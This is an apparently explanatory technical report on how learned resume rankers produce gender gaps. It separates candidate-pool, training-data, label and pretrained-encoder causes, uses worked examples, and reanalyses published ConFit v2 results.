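# Gender gaps in learned resume-ranking models: telling dataset imbalance from encoder bias

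## How a learned resume ranker works and how a gender gap is measured

A resume ranker is a model that scores each resume for a job post and sorts the candidates by score. Staffing firms and online job platforms use rankers because one opening can match thousands of stored profiles, and a recruiter reads only the top of the list. A learned ranker gets its scoring rule from data instead of having it written by hand. Part of the rule comes from a language model trained on large amounts of general text, and part from records of which candidates earlier recruiters accepted or rejected.

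Suppose such a ranker returns ten candidates for an engineering post, and eight of them are men. The right repair depends on the cause. Rebalancing the hiring records may do little about an association that came with the language model, and replacing the language model may do little if the cause is that recruiters preferred men. To find the cause, one has to know how the ranker turns a resume into a rank and what a reported gender gap measures.

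### From resume to rank

An encoder, a pretrained neural network that turns text into a vector, takes the resume as plain text and splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words). It computes a vector for each token that also depends on the tokens around it, then averages these vectors and scales the average to length one. The result is the resume's embedding. *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps for a matching system at the staffing firm ManpowerGroup. The system's encoder has about 300 million parameters and represents every text as 768 numbers, none of which alone stands for experience or gender.

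The same encoder turns the job post into an embedding. The match score is the cosine similarity of the resume and job post embeddings, which is the cosine of the angle between them. If both vectors have length one, the score is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a closer match. The system scores every resume this way and sorts the resumes by score.

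Deployed systems add steps around this core. At ManpowerGroup, a language model first rewrites resumes and job posts into fixed fields such as role, skills and education. The system then merges the embedding ranking with a keyword ranking and filters out candidates who live too far away or are unavailable. Any of these steps can change the proportion of women on the list, so a gap in the output may not come from the encoder.

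A bi-encoder ranker embeds resumes and job posts separately. This makes it fast, because the firm can embed every resume once, store the results, and embed only the job post when an opening arrives. A cross-encoder takes the resume and job post together as one text and scores the pair. It is usually more accurate because it can relate a phrase in the resume directly to a requirement in the post, but it has to run again for every pair. *Sentence-BERT* (2019), an early paper on bi-encoders for sentences, reports that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences took about 65 hours with a cross-encoder and about five seconds with a bi-encoder.

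Many systems therefore use a bi-encoder to pick a shortlist and a slower model to re-order it. *ConFit v3* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to re-order the top 20 resumes from an embedding ranker. On a recruiting firm's data, this raised nDCG@10 from 52.3 to 60.8. nDCG@10 is a score out of 100 that measures how near the top the accepted candidates rank. Re-ordering cannot bring back a resume that missed the top 20, so if the bi-encoder shortlists only three women, the final ten can include at most three.

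Another option is to freeze the encoder and train only a small scorer, such as a neural network of a few layers, on its embeddings. *ConFit* (Yu, Zhang and Yu, 2024) tested boosted decision trees as a baseline scorer. Trained on embeddings from an OpenAI encoder of the time, with fewer than 7,000 labelled pairs, the trees reached an nDCG@10 of 9.9 for ranking resumes, against 48.1 for cosine similarity between the same embeddings. However, freezing the encoder makes a gender gap easier to trace, because hiring data cannot alter the embeddings. What the scorer learned from recruiters stays separate from what the encoder had already learned, whereas fine-tuning the encoder combines the two in the same weights.

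### How hiring decisions enter the model

During pretraining, the encoder learns from general text which words and passages tend to go together, without using any hiring decisions. Fine-tuning then trains it further on task data, here records that pair a resume with a job post and show whether the employer accepted the candidate, often for an interview rather than the job.

The usual method is contrastive. Take a job post J and a resume R⁺ that the employer accepted for it. Fine-tuning should raise the score s(R⁺, J) above the scores of other resumes R₁⁻, R₂⁻ and so on, which are called negatives. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

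L = −log [ exp(s(R⁺, J)/T) / ( exp(s(R⁺, J)/T) + Σᵢ exp(s(Rᵢ⁻, J)/T) ) ]

To compute the loss, every score is exponentiated, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the accepted resume's share of the total. It nears zero as that share nears one. The temperature, T, is a small number that magnifies differences between scores. *ConfIt v2* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets T to 0.01 for one encoder and 0.05 for another, and adds a second term of the same form for ranking job posts for each resume.

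For example, if T is 0.05, the accepted resume scores 0.80, and two negatives score 0.75 and 0.40, then the accepted resume holds 73% of the total and the loss is 0.31. Training lowers each negative's score in proportion to its share of the total, which is 27% for the negative at 0.75 and about 0.02% for the one at 0.40. Fine-tuning therefore depends almost entirely on candidates who closely resemble the accepted one, and on whatever in their texts tells them apart. That difference may be a missing certificate or a gender cue, meaning anything in a resume that reveals gender, whether explicit (a name, a pronoun) or implicit (wording, hobbies, the pattern of a career).

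The choice of negatives therefore matters a good deal. The ranker trains on small batches of accepted pairs, and the option that takes the least compute is to treat the resumes accepted for the other posts in the batch as negatives for this one. Most of these are easy to tell from a match, so developers often add hard negatives, which are non-matching resumes that come close to a match. The original *ConFit* used rejected applicants, on the assumption that people who apply for a post are usually a close match even if they are rejected. In *ConFit v2*, Yu and colleagues instead draw them from resumes that an earlier version of the ranker placed in the top 3% to 4%. They skip the very top because many resumes there are good matches that haven't been labeled. ManpowerGroup's preferred model uses only accepted pairs and in-batch negatives. Rejections never enter its loss, so recruiters' past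 preferences can affect it only through the list of people they accepted.

Labels are scarce in all such data because each candidate applies to a few jobs and each recruiter reviews a few resumes. The recruiting dataset in *ConFit v2* has 9,469 job posts and 41,279 resumes, or about 391 million possible pairs. It has 48,096 decisions, about one for every 8,000 pairs. A missing label also doesn't mean that the candidate was rejected. When Yu and colleagues inspected the hardest training cases for *ConFit v3*, they found many resumes that looked stronger than the accepted one. Those candidates had probably never applied.

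The existing labels are noisy. Yashwant and colleagues list candidate no-shows and client preferences among the factors other than fit that affect outcomes. *ConFit v2* reports a manual review of 30 resumes that its ranker had wrongly placed near the top. In 43% of cases, nothing in the resume or job post explained why the employer had rejected the candidate.

### One list, several gaps

A gender gap is a difference between men and women in ranking outcomes, and its size depends on which outcome is measured. For example, suppose a job post has 40 candidates, 28 men and 12 women. Six of the women rank 3rd, 5th, 12th, 14th, 17th and 19th, and the other six are in the bottom half. Sixteen of the men and four of the women are qualified, including everyone in the top ten.

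| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pool share (women among all candidates) | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Top-10 share (women among the first ten) | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Impact ratio (women's selection rate ÷ men's) | (2/12) ÷ (8/28) | 0.58 |
| Recall gap (qualified men in the top ten − qualified women) | 8/16 − 2/4 | 0 points |
| Rank shift for the woman at rank 12 | 9 − 12 | −3 places |

The top-10 share means little unless it is compared with the pool share. Eight men in the top ten is a surplus here, where men make up 70% of the pool, but would be a shortfall in a pool that was 90% male. A single cut-off can also mislead. Women make up 30% of the pool in the example, but 40% of the top five, 20% of the top ten and 30% of the top twenty, so the list favours women at the first cut-off, disfavours them at the second and matches the pool at the third. *Causal Synthetic Data Generation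 in Recruitment* (Iommi, Mastropietro and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that compares the two shares at several cut-offs (the first 5, 10, 15 and so on) and gives the early ones more weight.

The impact ratio comes from employment law. For a resume ranker, a candidate counts as selected if they place in the top k. In *Employee Selection Procedures*, guidance from the US Labor Department's office for federal contractors (OFCCP), the ratio is the disfavored group's selection rate divided by the favored group's, and a result below 0.80 is an initial indicator of adverse impact. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), from New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), requires bias audits of hiring tools to compare each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group.

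The 0.80 benchmark, which comes from guidelines issued in 1978, now has weaker federal backing. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that a Justice Department opinion of June 2026 found the guidelines' approach to disparate impact inconsistent with Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The National Law Review reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to rescind parts of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026. These changes don't affect the ratio's use as a description of a ranked list.

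The example's ratio of 0.58 is well below 0.80, but a third woman in the top ten would bring it to exactly 1. Ten candidates drawn at random from these 40 would include two women or fewer about 36% of the time, so we need many job posts to tell a pattern from luck.

Recall is the proportion of qualified candidates who reach the top k. On the same list, it is 50% for both men and women, so the recall gap is zero even though the other measure shows a gap. The two results differ because 57% of the men in the pool are labeled qualified, compared with only 33% of the women. The ranker is fair by this measure if those labels are correct, but they usually come from past recruiters' decisions, and biased labels can hide the bias that the recall gap is meant to detect. If the recruiters overlooked two qualified women who sit below the top ten, women's recall is two in six, and the gap is 17 percentage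 points.

### Counterfactual twins

All the measures so far compare different people, who differ in more than gender. A counterfactual twin avoids this problem because it is a copy of a resume that differs only in its gender cues, so any change in rank comes from those cues. Economists have long tested employers the same way, by sending out matched fictitious applications.

Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, a benchmark from the freelance platform Malt, set out the procedure. Keep every competitor's resume and score as they are. Score the feminine and the masculine version of one resume separately against that fixed background, and give each a rank equal to one plus the number of competitors who score higher. The signed rank shift is then

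Δ = rank of the masculine version − rank of the feminine version

and a negative value means that the masculine version did better. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), an audit of hiring models, also swaps one altered resume at a time into an otherwise fixed pool. In the example, the woman at rank 12 would stand at rank 9 with masculine cues. Her shift is −3, and it carries her into the top ten. So the ranker does respond to gender, on a list whose recall gap is zero.

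If one candidate gains three places and another loses three, the signed average is zero even though both candidates' ranks changed, so Jouanneau and colleagues also report the average size of the shifts regardless of sign. Direction alone can also mislead. For one encoder on English profiles, their index of direction, which runs from −1 to 1, was −0.99, an almost uniform preference for the masculine version, but the average shift was 0.41 of a place, too small for a recruiter to notice. Their third measure is the proportion of cases where both twins reach the top k, among those where at least one does.

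A twin test covers only the edited cues. Malt's twins differ in pronouns, grammatical agreement and gendered job titles, but the test leaves out names, career gaps and occupational stereotypes, as its designers point out. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* either states the attribute at the top of the resume or signals it through the candidate's name. It calls the name an implicit cue, whereas this report counts names as explicit. A ranker could show no shift under either design and still score women lower for a period of part-time work.

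The choice of background also matters. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) gives all candidates for a post the same altered identity, ranks them against one another, and compares that ranking with the original. If the model takes the same amount off every woman's score, the ranking doesn't change, so only the paper's separate measure of score changes would detect the penalty. None of the nine altered identities changes gender alone; each also changes age, place of residence, language or disability, so they are not gender twins in the sense used here.

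Their results show that measures can disagree. Across five job posts with 100 candidates each, at least 84% of the original top ten stayed there under every altered identity, which passed the 0.80 threshold. But changing the identity to an older woman with a disability shifted candidates by 5.3 places on average, enough to cross the audit's threshold for further investigation.

Most of this research records gender as binary. Malt's twins come only in masculine and feminine forms, and *ConFit v2* reports male and female shares. Iommi and colleagues divide people into male and not male, which puts women and non-binary people in one group. None of these designs can detect a gap specific to non-binary candidates.

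### What could lie behind the eight men

The candidate pool may hold few women, or few with the experience the post requires. The hiring data may contain fewer women than men, overall or within the occupation (sample imbalance), or show a lower acceptance rate for women (label imbalance). Any part of that gap in acceptance rates that remains between equally qualified men and women is label bias. The encoder may have learned in pretraining to associate certain kinds of work with men, and those associations may affect its match scores (encoder bias). The training method, particularly the choice of negatives, may widen or narrow a difference that comes from the data and the encoder. Several of these causes can affect one ranker at once, and any of them can produce the same eight names.

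## How hiring data and a pretrained encoder each create a gap

The gaps from the hiring data and the encoder are calculated differently, but the two causes interact, because a penalty in the hiring data can affect the scores only through gender cues that the encoder can detect.

### The candidate pool

If a ranker's scores have the same distribution for men and women, any cut-off selects both at the same rate, so the share of women in the top k equals their share of the pool on average. With 30 women among 100 candidates, the top ten includes three women on average. A firm that wants more women at the top without favouring them in the scores has to bring more women into the pool.

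*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) uses data on 88,666 applications for analyst, consulting and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 company between 2016 and 2019. Women made up 33% of applicants and 34% of hires, so the gender imbalance among hires closely matched the one in the applicant pool. This doesn't settle whether the firm treated women fairly, because similar hiring rates could hide a penalty if the women who applied were better qualified than the men.

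Pools also differ in how well people fit the job. If a smaller share of women than men have the required experience, a ranker that measures experience correctly will select women at a lower rate. A small difference in average scores also has a larger effect as the cut-off gets stricter. Suppose women are 30% of a large pool, scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for both groups, and the women's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower. Women then make up about 25% of the top half, 20% of the top tenth and 16% of the top hundredth. This happens whatever lowered the average, so a bias too small to notice in the scores can still be visible at the top of a long list.

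Whether such a difference should be attributed to the pool or the ranker depends on what the job requires. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, separates a gap that task-relevant features explain from the gap that remains between people whose relevant features are identical. This distinction is hard to make for features like working hours. Iommi and colleagues built an adjustable causal link from gender to working hours into their synthetic resumes. In such data, a ranker that rewards full-time work would place women lower even without using gender. That ranking fairly reflects the pool if the job requires full-time hours, but is biased otherwise.

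### Too few women in the training data

Sample imbalance affects how accurately a model scores women. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the difference between two groups' error rates into three parts:

error gap = | (N₁ − N₀) + (B₁ − B₀) + (V₁ − V₀) |

N is noise, the error that even the best possible predictor would make from the recorded features. B is bias in the statistical sense, the error of a model that is too simple for the group or fits it badly. V is variance, the error that comes from which examples happened to be in the training set. With few women in the data, the model learns about them from a small number of examples, so its variance for them is high. Collecting more examples reduces variance but not noise.

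Chen and colleagues tested this on census records of 32,561 people, using a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 45% of the high-earning women and 39% of the high-earning men. When the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap between the two miss rates fell by 40%. Extrapolating this trend, they estimated that a gap of about four percentage points would remain with unlimited data. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men, perhaps because the recorded features explained men's salaries better. If so, the remedy would be to record finer job categories rather than add more people.

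In another test, Chen and colleagues predicted book ratings from review text. The squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men, and they estimated that sampling more of the less represented gender might remove the difference entirely. In their hospital data, however, the largest ethnic group did not have the most accurate predictions, so group size alone does not determine accuracy. These models are old and simple, but the decomposition doesn't depend on the type of model. It does assume that the labels are right, and the study left out historical bias in labels.

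Lower accuracy for women also doesn't by itself establish a gender gap in ranking, because it can either raise or lower their share of the top k. In the earlier pool, 30% of candidates are women, and we assume here that both groups have the same average score. If unstable estimates spread the women's scores a quarter wider than the men's, women fill about 41% of the top tenth, some of them by luck. If the model instead keeps women's scores close to the average, so that their spread is a fifth narrower than the men's, they fill about 20%. In both cases the model orders women less reliably than men. An auditor therefore can't infer that scarce data is the cause just from finding few women at the top.

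Imbalance within occupations has a more predictable effect. Suppose employers made only fair decisions, and men make up 80% of the people they accepted for developer posts and 20% of those they accepted for office administration. If a new resume fits both kinds of work equally well, then by Bayes' rule a cue that the candidate is a man raises the probability of "developer" from 50% to 80%, and a cue that the candidate is a woman lowers it to 20%. Gender predicts occupation in this data, so a model that minimises its error will use it.

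Contrastive training with in-batch negatives compares people accepted for a developer post with people accepted for other posts, such as administrator, and gender can help the ranker tell these groups apart. Gender becomes less useful once the ranker can separate them by skills alone, but it still helps with people whose text is ambiguous, such as career changers. If the negatives are instead rejected applicants for the same developer post, gender helps only if men and women had different acceptance rates, which is label imbalance.

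### Biased decisions as labels

Suppose recruiters accept 20% of the men and 14% of the women with a given set of qualifications. A model that predicts their decisions as accurately as possible must give a man with those qualifications a 20% chance of acceptance and a woman 14%. This gap can arise without an explicit penalty for women, because any gender cue in the resume improves the model's predictions.

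The contrastive loss has the same effect when it compares pairs of resumes. If recruiters decide separately on a man and a woman with these qualifications, they accept only the man in 17.2% of such pairs and only the woman in 11.2%. So when training compares an accepted resume with a rejected one from the same pair, the man is the accepted candidate about 61% of the time. Because the two resumes otherwise match, the gender cue is one of the few features the model can use to lower the loss. Li and colleagues mention an audit of one screening model, which found that the two variables it favoured most were the name Jared and having played high school lacrosse. The name is an explicit gender cue, while lacrosse is at best an implicit one. We can't tell from this finding whether recruiters had preferred such men or had only seen more of them.

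Label bias differs from random errors in hiring labels, such as those from candidates who never turned up. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* distinguishes random label noise in diagnoses, which means a model needs more data to reach the same performance, from label bias, which is systematic error such as consistent underdiagnosis of one group. In hiring, random errors make the scores of men and women noisier without favoring either group, and a larger dataset averages them out. When the labels are biased, a larger dataset instead lets the model estimate the penalty more precisely. Collecting more data is therefore good advice for sample imbalance, but useless or harmful for biased labels.

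### Selective labels

A further defect of hiring records is that they contain outcomes only for the people whom somebody considered. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, after *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which uses bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant. In the New York data that Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues analysed in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), judges released about 74% of defendants. The judges chose who made up the rest, and nobody knows what those defendants would have done if released.

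In hiring, a much larger share of outcomes is missing. The company that Li and colleagues studied rejected 95% of applicants at the resume stage, and 90% of its interviews did not lead to a hire. So of 88,666 applications, roughly 4,400 led to an interview with an observable result, and about 440 led to a hire.

Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, proved that when a model is trained on biased selections, the direction of its bias depends on what it predicts. An example with invented numbers follows their argument. Suppose men and women with identical resumes go on to score between 40 and 60 points on job performance, evenly spread for both genders. A hiring manager can judge how each person will perform from an interview that leaves no record. Out of bias, the manager hires men who will score at least 50 but only women who will score at least 55. The manager therefore hires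 half of the men, who average 55 points, and a quarter of the women, who average 57.5.

| What the model learns to predict | Man | Woman | Who ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager's decision | 50% | 25% | Man |
| Performance, with everyone not hired counted as zero | 27.5 | 14.4 | Man |
| Performance, using only the people hired | 55 | 57.5 | Woman |

The first two models reproduce the manager's bias. The third reverses it, because the manager held women to a higher standard, and the more biased the manager is, the more that model favours women. Rambachan and Roth found the same pattern in a simulation using records of police searches in New York, where they varied the degree of bias against African Americans.

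The resume rankers described so far belong in the first row, because their label is an employer's decision to accept. Treating unlabelled resumes as negatives brings them close to the second row, since a woman whom recruiters overlooked then counts as a non-match. Bias reversal also requires conditions that hiring data seldom meets. The decision-maker must hold the group to a different standard and use information that the data lacks, and the outcome must be free of bias, which performance reviews may not be. The model must also receive group membership as an input or be able to reconstruct it from other features. If it can reconstruct membership only in part, the effect may go in either direction.

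Li and colleagues trained a model to predict whether the firm would hire the people it interviewed, a label that falls between a decision and an outcome. This model would have interviewed more women than the recruiters did, but it cut the share of Black and Hispanic candidates among those selected from 9.4% to 4.2%. So the effect differed by group even with the same label and data. A second model also gave extra credit to candidates whose quality was most uncertain, in order to learn from the results. It raised the share of Black and Hispanic candidates to 24.3% and also raised the share of women. The firm would have hired an estimated 27% of this model's picks, compared with 32% of the first model's and 10% of the recruiters'. Both models used coded facts such as degrees and job history, not embeddings.

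The usual statistical correction gives more weight to selected people who resemble those nobody selected. It can't help with a kind of candidate recruiters never accepted, because there is nobody to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail here even if the data contains everything the decision-maker saw. Differences between recruiters can help. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that a person who has no label under one decision-maker might have had one under another. Li and colleagues used differences between screeners in their checks. Applicants reached resume screeners at random, and those who got past the strict screeners did no better later than those who got past the lenient ones.

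Selective labels distort testing as well as training. The core difficulty is that the data for judging a new system comes from the decision process the system is meant to improve (D'Amour, 2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*). A recall gap calculated from past acceptances has this flaw.

### What the encoder brings

The last route needs no hiring records. General text puts "he" near some kinds of work more often than "she", and the encoder picks this up in pretraining. To see how this reaches a match score, split each embedding into one number that measures gender and a remainder that doesn't. For embeddings of length one, the score is then

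s(R, J) = r·j + (the match between the remainders)

where r is the resume's gender number and j is the job post's. Suppose a post has j = 0.10, slightly towards the male side. A man's resume has r = 0.15, and its counterfactual twin with feminine cues has r = −0.15. The product adds 0.015 to his score and takes 0.015 from hers, a difference of 0.03. That is small on a scale from −1 to 1, but close competitors are often separated by no more than this. For a post with j = −0.10 the same difference favours the woman, and for a post with j = 0 it disappears. Encoder bias can therefore lower women in one occupation and raise them in another, and an average over all posts may show nothing.

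Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, measured the job-post half of that product. They wrote 20 agentic job posts, with words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and 20 communal ones, with words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Two current embedding models, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding, turned the posts into vectors, along with eight male words ("he", "son") and eight female words ("she", "daughter"). Each post's association is

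a(J) = average cosine similarity to the male words − average cosine similarity to the female words

The effect size is the average association of the agentic posts minus that of the communal posts, divided by the standard deviation across all 40 posts. In Gemma-embedding, it was 1.42 for job titles and 1.01 for full descriptions. All four results from the two models were large, ranging from 1.01 to 1.45. But the agentic posts also had titles such as Senior Sales Strategist, and the communal posts had titles such as Patient Care Coordinator, so the test can't separate the gender associations of the wording from those of the occupation.

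The resume half concerns whether r differs between men and women at all. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) tested nine pretrained encoders on biographies and found substantial gender information in all of them, some of which remained after explicit cues were removed. *Unified Work Embeddings* (2025) reports significant gender associations both in a ranker built for work-related text and in MPNet, a general encoder.

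A score changes only when both halves are present and line up. Yadav (2026) therefore warns in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, an audit of six embedding models, that bias in the embeddings does not prove bias in a ranking. Kitahara and Yamaguchi found a hint that scores can follow the pattern. They asked six small chat models, playing a recruiter, to rate from 1 to 10 how well each post suited a candidate whose profile was identical except for a stated gender. Women averaged 6.72 and men 6.85 on agentic posts, while women averaged 7.53 and men 7.11 on communal posts. The order flips with the type of post, as the product r·j would predict, although a chat model that reads an explicit label differs from an embedding ranker.

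### An illustrative model of fine-tuning

A fine-tuned ranker depends on both the encoder's starting point and what fine-tuning adds from the labels. A toy model shows how the balance between the two changes with the amount of data. Its numbers are invented and don't describe any actual ranker.

The centred gender variable g is 1 − p for a woman and −p for a man, where p is the share of women in the training data. Its mean is zero and its variance is v = p(1 − p). A recruiter's label is the sum of the candidate's skill, d × g and random error, where the label penalty d is the difference between the labels of a woman and an equally skilled man. The ranker's score is its estimate of skill plus w × g, so w is the difference in score between that same woman and man. Before fine-tuning, w equals w₀, the weight that comes with the encoder.

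Assume that gender is uncorrelated with skill, so that the skill part can be left aside. Each labelled example then adds v(w − d)² to the squared error on average, apart from a constant. Fine-tuning also tends to stay near its starting point, because developers use small steps and stop early. The term L(w − w₀)² stands in for that tendency, where L is the strength of the pull (not the contrastive loss, which had the same letter). With n labelled examples, fine-tuning minimises

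n·v·(w − d)² + L·(w − w₀)²

The minimum lies where the derivative is zero, that is, where n·v·(w − d) + L·(w − w₀) = 0. Solving for w gives

w = (L·w₀ + n·v·d) / (L + n·v)

This is an average of the encoder's weight and the label penalty, weighted by L and n·v respectively. The n·v term grows with every example.

Let w₀ = −0.10, L = 200 and p = 0.28, so v is about 0.20. The value of d is −0.30 for biased labels and 0 for fair labels. For comparison, the last column shows the results of starting from an encoder with no gender weight.

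| Labelled examples (n) | Biased encoder, biased labels | Biased encoder, fair labels | Neutral encoder, biased labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| 100 | −0.12 | −0.09 | −0.03 |
| 1,000 | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| 10,000 | −0.28 | −0.01 | −0.27 |

With no fine-tuning, the encoder accounts for the whole gap. At about 330 fine-tuning examples, the encoder and the labels contribute equally. Switching to the neutral encoder would remove a quarter of the gap at 1,000 examples and about 3% at 10,000. Whether the data or the encoder is the main cause therefore depends on the amount of fine-tuning. Two teams could run the same encoder swap on the same kind of ranker, one tuned lightly and the other heavily, and reach opposite conclusions that are each correct for their own ranker.

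Sample imbalance also prolongs the bias that comes from the encoder, because it lowers v. With fair labels, the encoder's weight falls to half its initial size when n·v equals L. That takes 800 examples if women are half of the data, about 990 if they are 28%, and about 4,200 if they are 5%.

The model has a single gender variable, whereas real resumes contain proxies for gender, such as part-time work, which may also be related to skill. It is linear, so the penalty is the same for every woman and every post. A neural network can learn to penalise women only for senior engineering posts, or only after a career gap, and one average weight would hide that. The model also treats skill estimates as equally noisy for men and women, although the smaller group's are usually noisier. The pull L depends on the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the training method, as well as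 on the encoder. Contrastive training in particular concentrates on close competitors, so 1,000 hard comparisons may move the weight more than 1,000 easy ones.

### Why the causes interact

In the table, the last two columns add up to the first, so the contributions of the encoder and the labels can be separated, but only because the model gives the ranker a perfect gender variable. A real ranker has to infer gender from the embedding, and how well it can do so depends on the encoder.

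Let R² be the share of the variation in gender that a linear formula can predict from the embedding. If the other assumptions still hold, the part of the embedding that reveals gender carries no information about skill, and a linear scorer trains on unlimited biased labels with the encoder frozen, then the scorer learns an average gap of R² × d. The gap is the full −0.30 when the embedding reveals gender completely, and −0.15 when R² = 0.5. When R² = 0 the scorer learns no gap, because it can't predict the recruiters' penalty from the embedding and the penalty acts as random error in the labels.

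Biased labels need a gender signal to act on, and the encoder supplies it. The signal can be present even if the encoder's own match scores are fair. An encoder's output may indicate that a resume is a woman's without placing it any further from an engineering post, in which case w₀ is zero and R² is high. A twin test before fine-tuning would show no gap. Training on biased labels would then produce the whole gap, and the developers would probably blame the data. They would be only half right, because the same labels would have produced no gap with an encoder whose output carried no gender signal. When both causes are necessary, there is no unique way to assign a percentage of the gap to each.

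Results on scrubbed biographies suggest that deleting names and pronouns lowers R², but not to zero. Fine-tuning the encoder itself can raise it again. If distinguishing men from women helps predict the labels, training strengthens whatever remaining cues allow it, so an encoder that captures gender weakly at first may capture it more strongly after enough biased examples. Experiments that plant a known penalty in the labels can measure the size of this effect.

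Once a ranker is in use, encoder bias also affects the hiring data. Recruiters read only the top of the list, so when an encoder places women lower for some posts, those too far down are neither accepted nor rejected and get no label. The next round of training data then has fewer women in those occupations, and fair decisions about the few who were seen correct the encoder more slowly than they would in a balanced dataset.

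## Gender gaps in rankers trained on real hiring records

Papers on rankers trained on real hiring decisions rarely report gender gaps. Yu and colleagues wrote in *ConFit v2* (2025), and again in *ConFit v3* a year later, that they knew of little work on bias in systems that match resumes to jobs. Their own analysis in *ConFit v2* takes up less than a page and reports men's average share of the top ten for four versions of one ranker, trained on one company's records.

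### What the analysis measured

The records are English and Chinese data from the hiring company Intellipro. Each label indicates whether a candidate was accepted for an interview, and the training set has 19,042 acceptances and 29,054 rejections. Yu and colleagues removed gender, names and contact details, and they deleted the names of colleges and employers or replaced them with numeric codes. These changes removed the explicit gender cues and some implicit ones, such as attendance at a women's college. The ranker's input was a structured summary with fields such as languages, industry, job function and past positions.

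For the gender test, the researchers put gender back into the resumes and retrained the ranker. They also compared two kinds of hard negatives. The baseline ranker, ConFit\*, uses applicants whom recruiters rejected. The alternative, runner-up mining, uses resumes that an earlier version of the ranker scored fairly high. The test set has 200 job posts and 3,000 resumes.

| Hard negatives | Gender in the resumes | Men in the top ten | Women in the top ten |
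|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicants | Removed | 70.43% | 29.57% |
| Rejected applicants | Restored | 75.63% | 24.37% |
| Runner-ups | Removed | 66.67% | 33.33% |
| Runner-ups | Restored | 69.72% | 30.28% |

Restoring gender raised men's share by 5.2 percentage points with rejected applicants as negatives and by about 3 points with runners-up. Yu and colleagues report these changes as roughly 10% and 6% because they measure the gap between men's and women's shares, which grows by twice as much. The larger change gives men about half a place more in a list of ten.

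### Comparing the top ten with the pool

Men made up 72% of the resumes in the training data. Yu and colleagues do not report the gender make-up of the 3,000 test resumes. If they drew these resumes at random from the same records, men's share should be within about two percentage points of 72%. The table shows how much the impact ratio (women's selection rate divided by men's) depends on that share.

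| Version | Pool 65% men | Pool 72% men | Pool 80% men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicants, gender removed | 0.78 | 1.08 | 1.68 |
| Rejected applicants, gender restored | 0.60 | 0.83 | 1.29 |
| Runner-ups, gender removed | 0.93 | 1.29 | 2.00 |
| Runner-ups, gender restored | 0.81 | 1.12 | 1.74 |

If the pool was 72% male, three of the four versions selected women at a higher rate than men, and the fourth selected women at just over 0.80 times the rate of men, which is above the benchmark. The version with the fewest men at the top would have selected men at 0.78 times the rate of women, so an auditor who compares each group with the most selected one would flag it for under-selecting men. If the pool was 65% male, all four versions selected women at a lower rate than men.

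The whole pool may also be the wrong comparison. Yu and colleagues show that the balance of men and women differs between industries, and the test posts may over-represent some industries. Suppose half of the pool are engineers, 85% of them men, and half are administrators, 59% of them men, which makes the pool 72% male. A ranker that always picks the right profession and ignores gender would average 78.5% men if three-quarters of the posts were for engineers, and 65.5% if only a quarter were. All four reported shares lie between these two values, so we can't conclude from any one of them that the ranker treated men and women differently. But if all four versions ranked the same test set, the mix of posts can't explain the differences between them.

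Those differences have no confidence intervals. The top tens for 200 posts contain 2,000 places. If each place were an independent draw, the standard error of each share would be about one point, and a rise of 5.2 points would be hard to attribute to chance. The real uncertainty is larger, because the same candidate can appear in many lists and a second training run would produce a somewhat different ranker. It would be larger still if the shares left out candidates whose gender was unknown. With only 300 places counted, the difference would have a standard error of 3.6 points. A single count of 2,000 places would give shares that are multiples of 0.05%. None of the four shares is, so they must either be averages over several runs or exclude some places.

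### How runner-up mining works

Rejected applicants are scarce, so Yu and colleagues developed a way to find hard negatives among resumes that no recruiter had labelled for the post. It has five steps:

1. Train the encoder on accepted pairs, with only the other resumes and posts in each batch as negatives.
2. Use this encoder to score every resume against every job post in the training data.
3. Sort the pairs by score and keep those between the top 3% and the top 4%.
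4. Draw resumes and job posts at random from this band to serve as hard negatives.
5. Return to the original pretrained encoder and train it again, with the drawn examples in place of the rejected applicants.

If the 3% to 4% band applies to each post separately, it covers about 410 of the 41,279 training resumes, from roughly rank 1,240 to rank 1,650. It starts that far down the list to skip the unlabelled good matches near the top. Yu and colleagues tried five bands and measured nDCG over the first 100 places. For ranking resumes, nDCG was 48.4 with negatives from the top 1% and 51.0 with negatives from the 3% to 4% band. Repeating the procedure with the newly trained encoder helped at first, but the gains shrank with further rounds.

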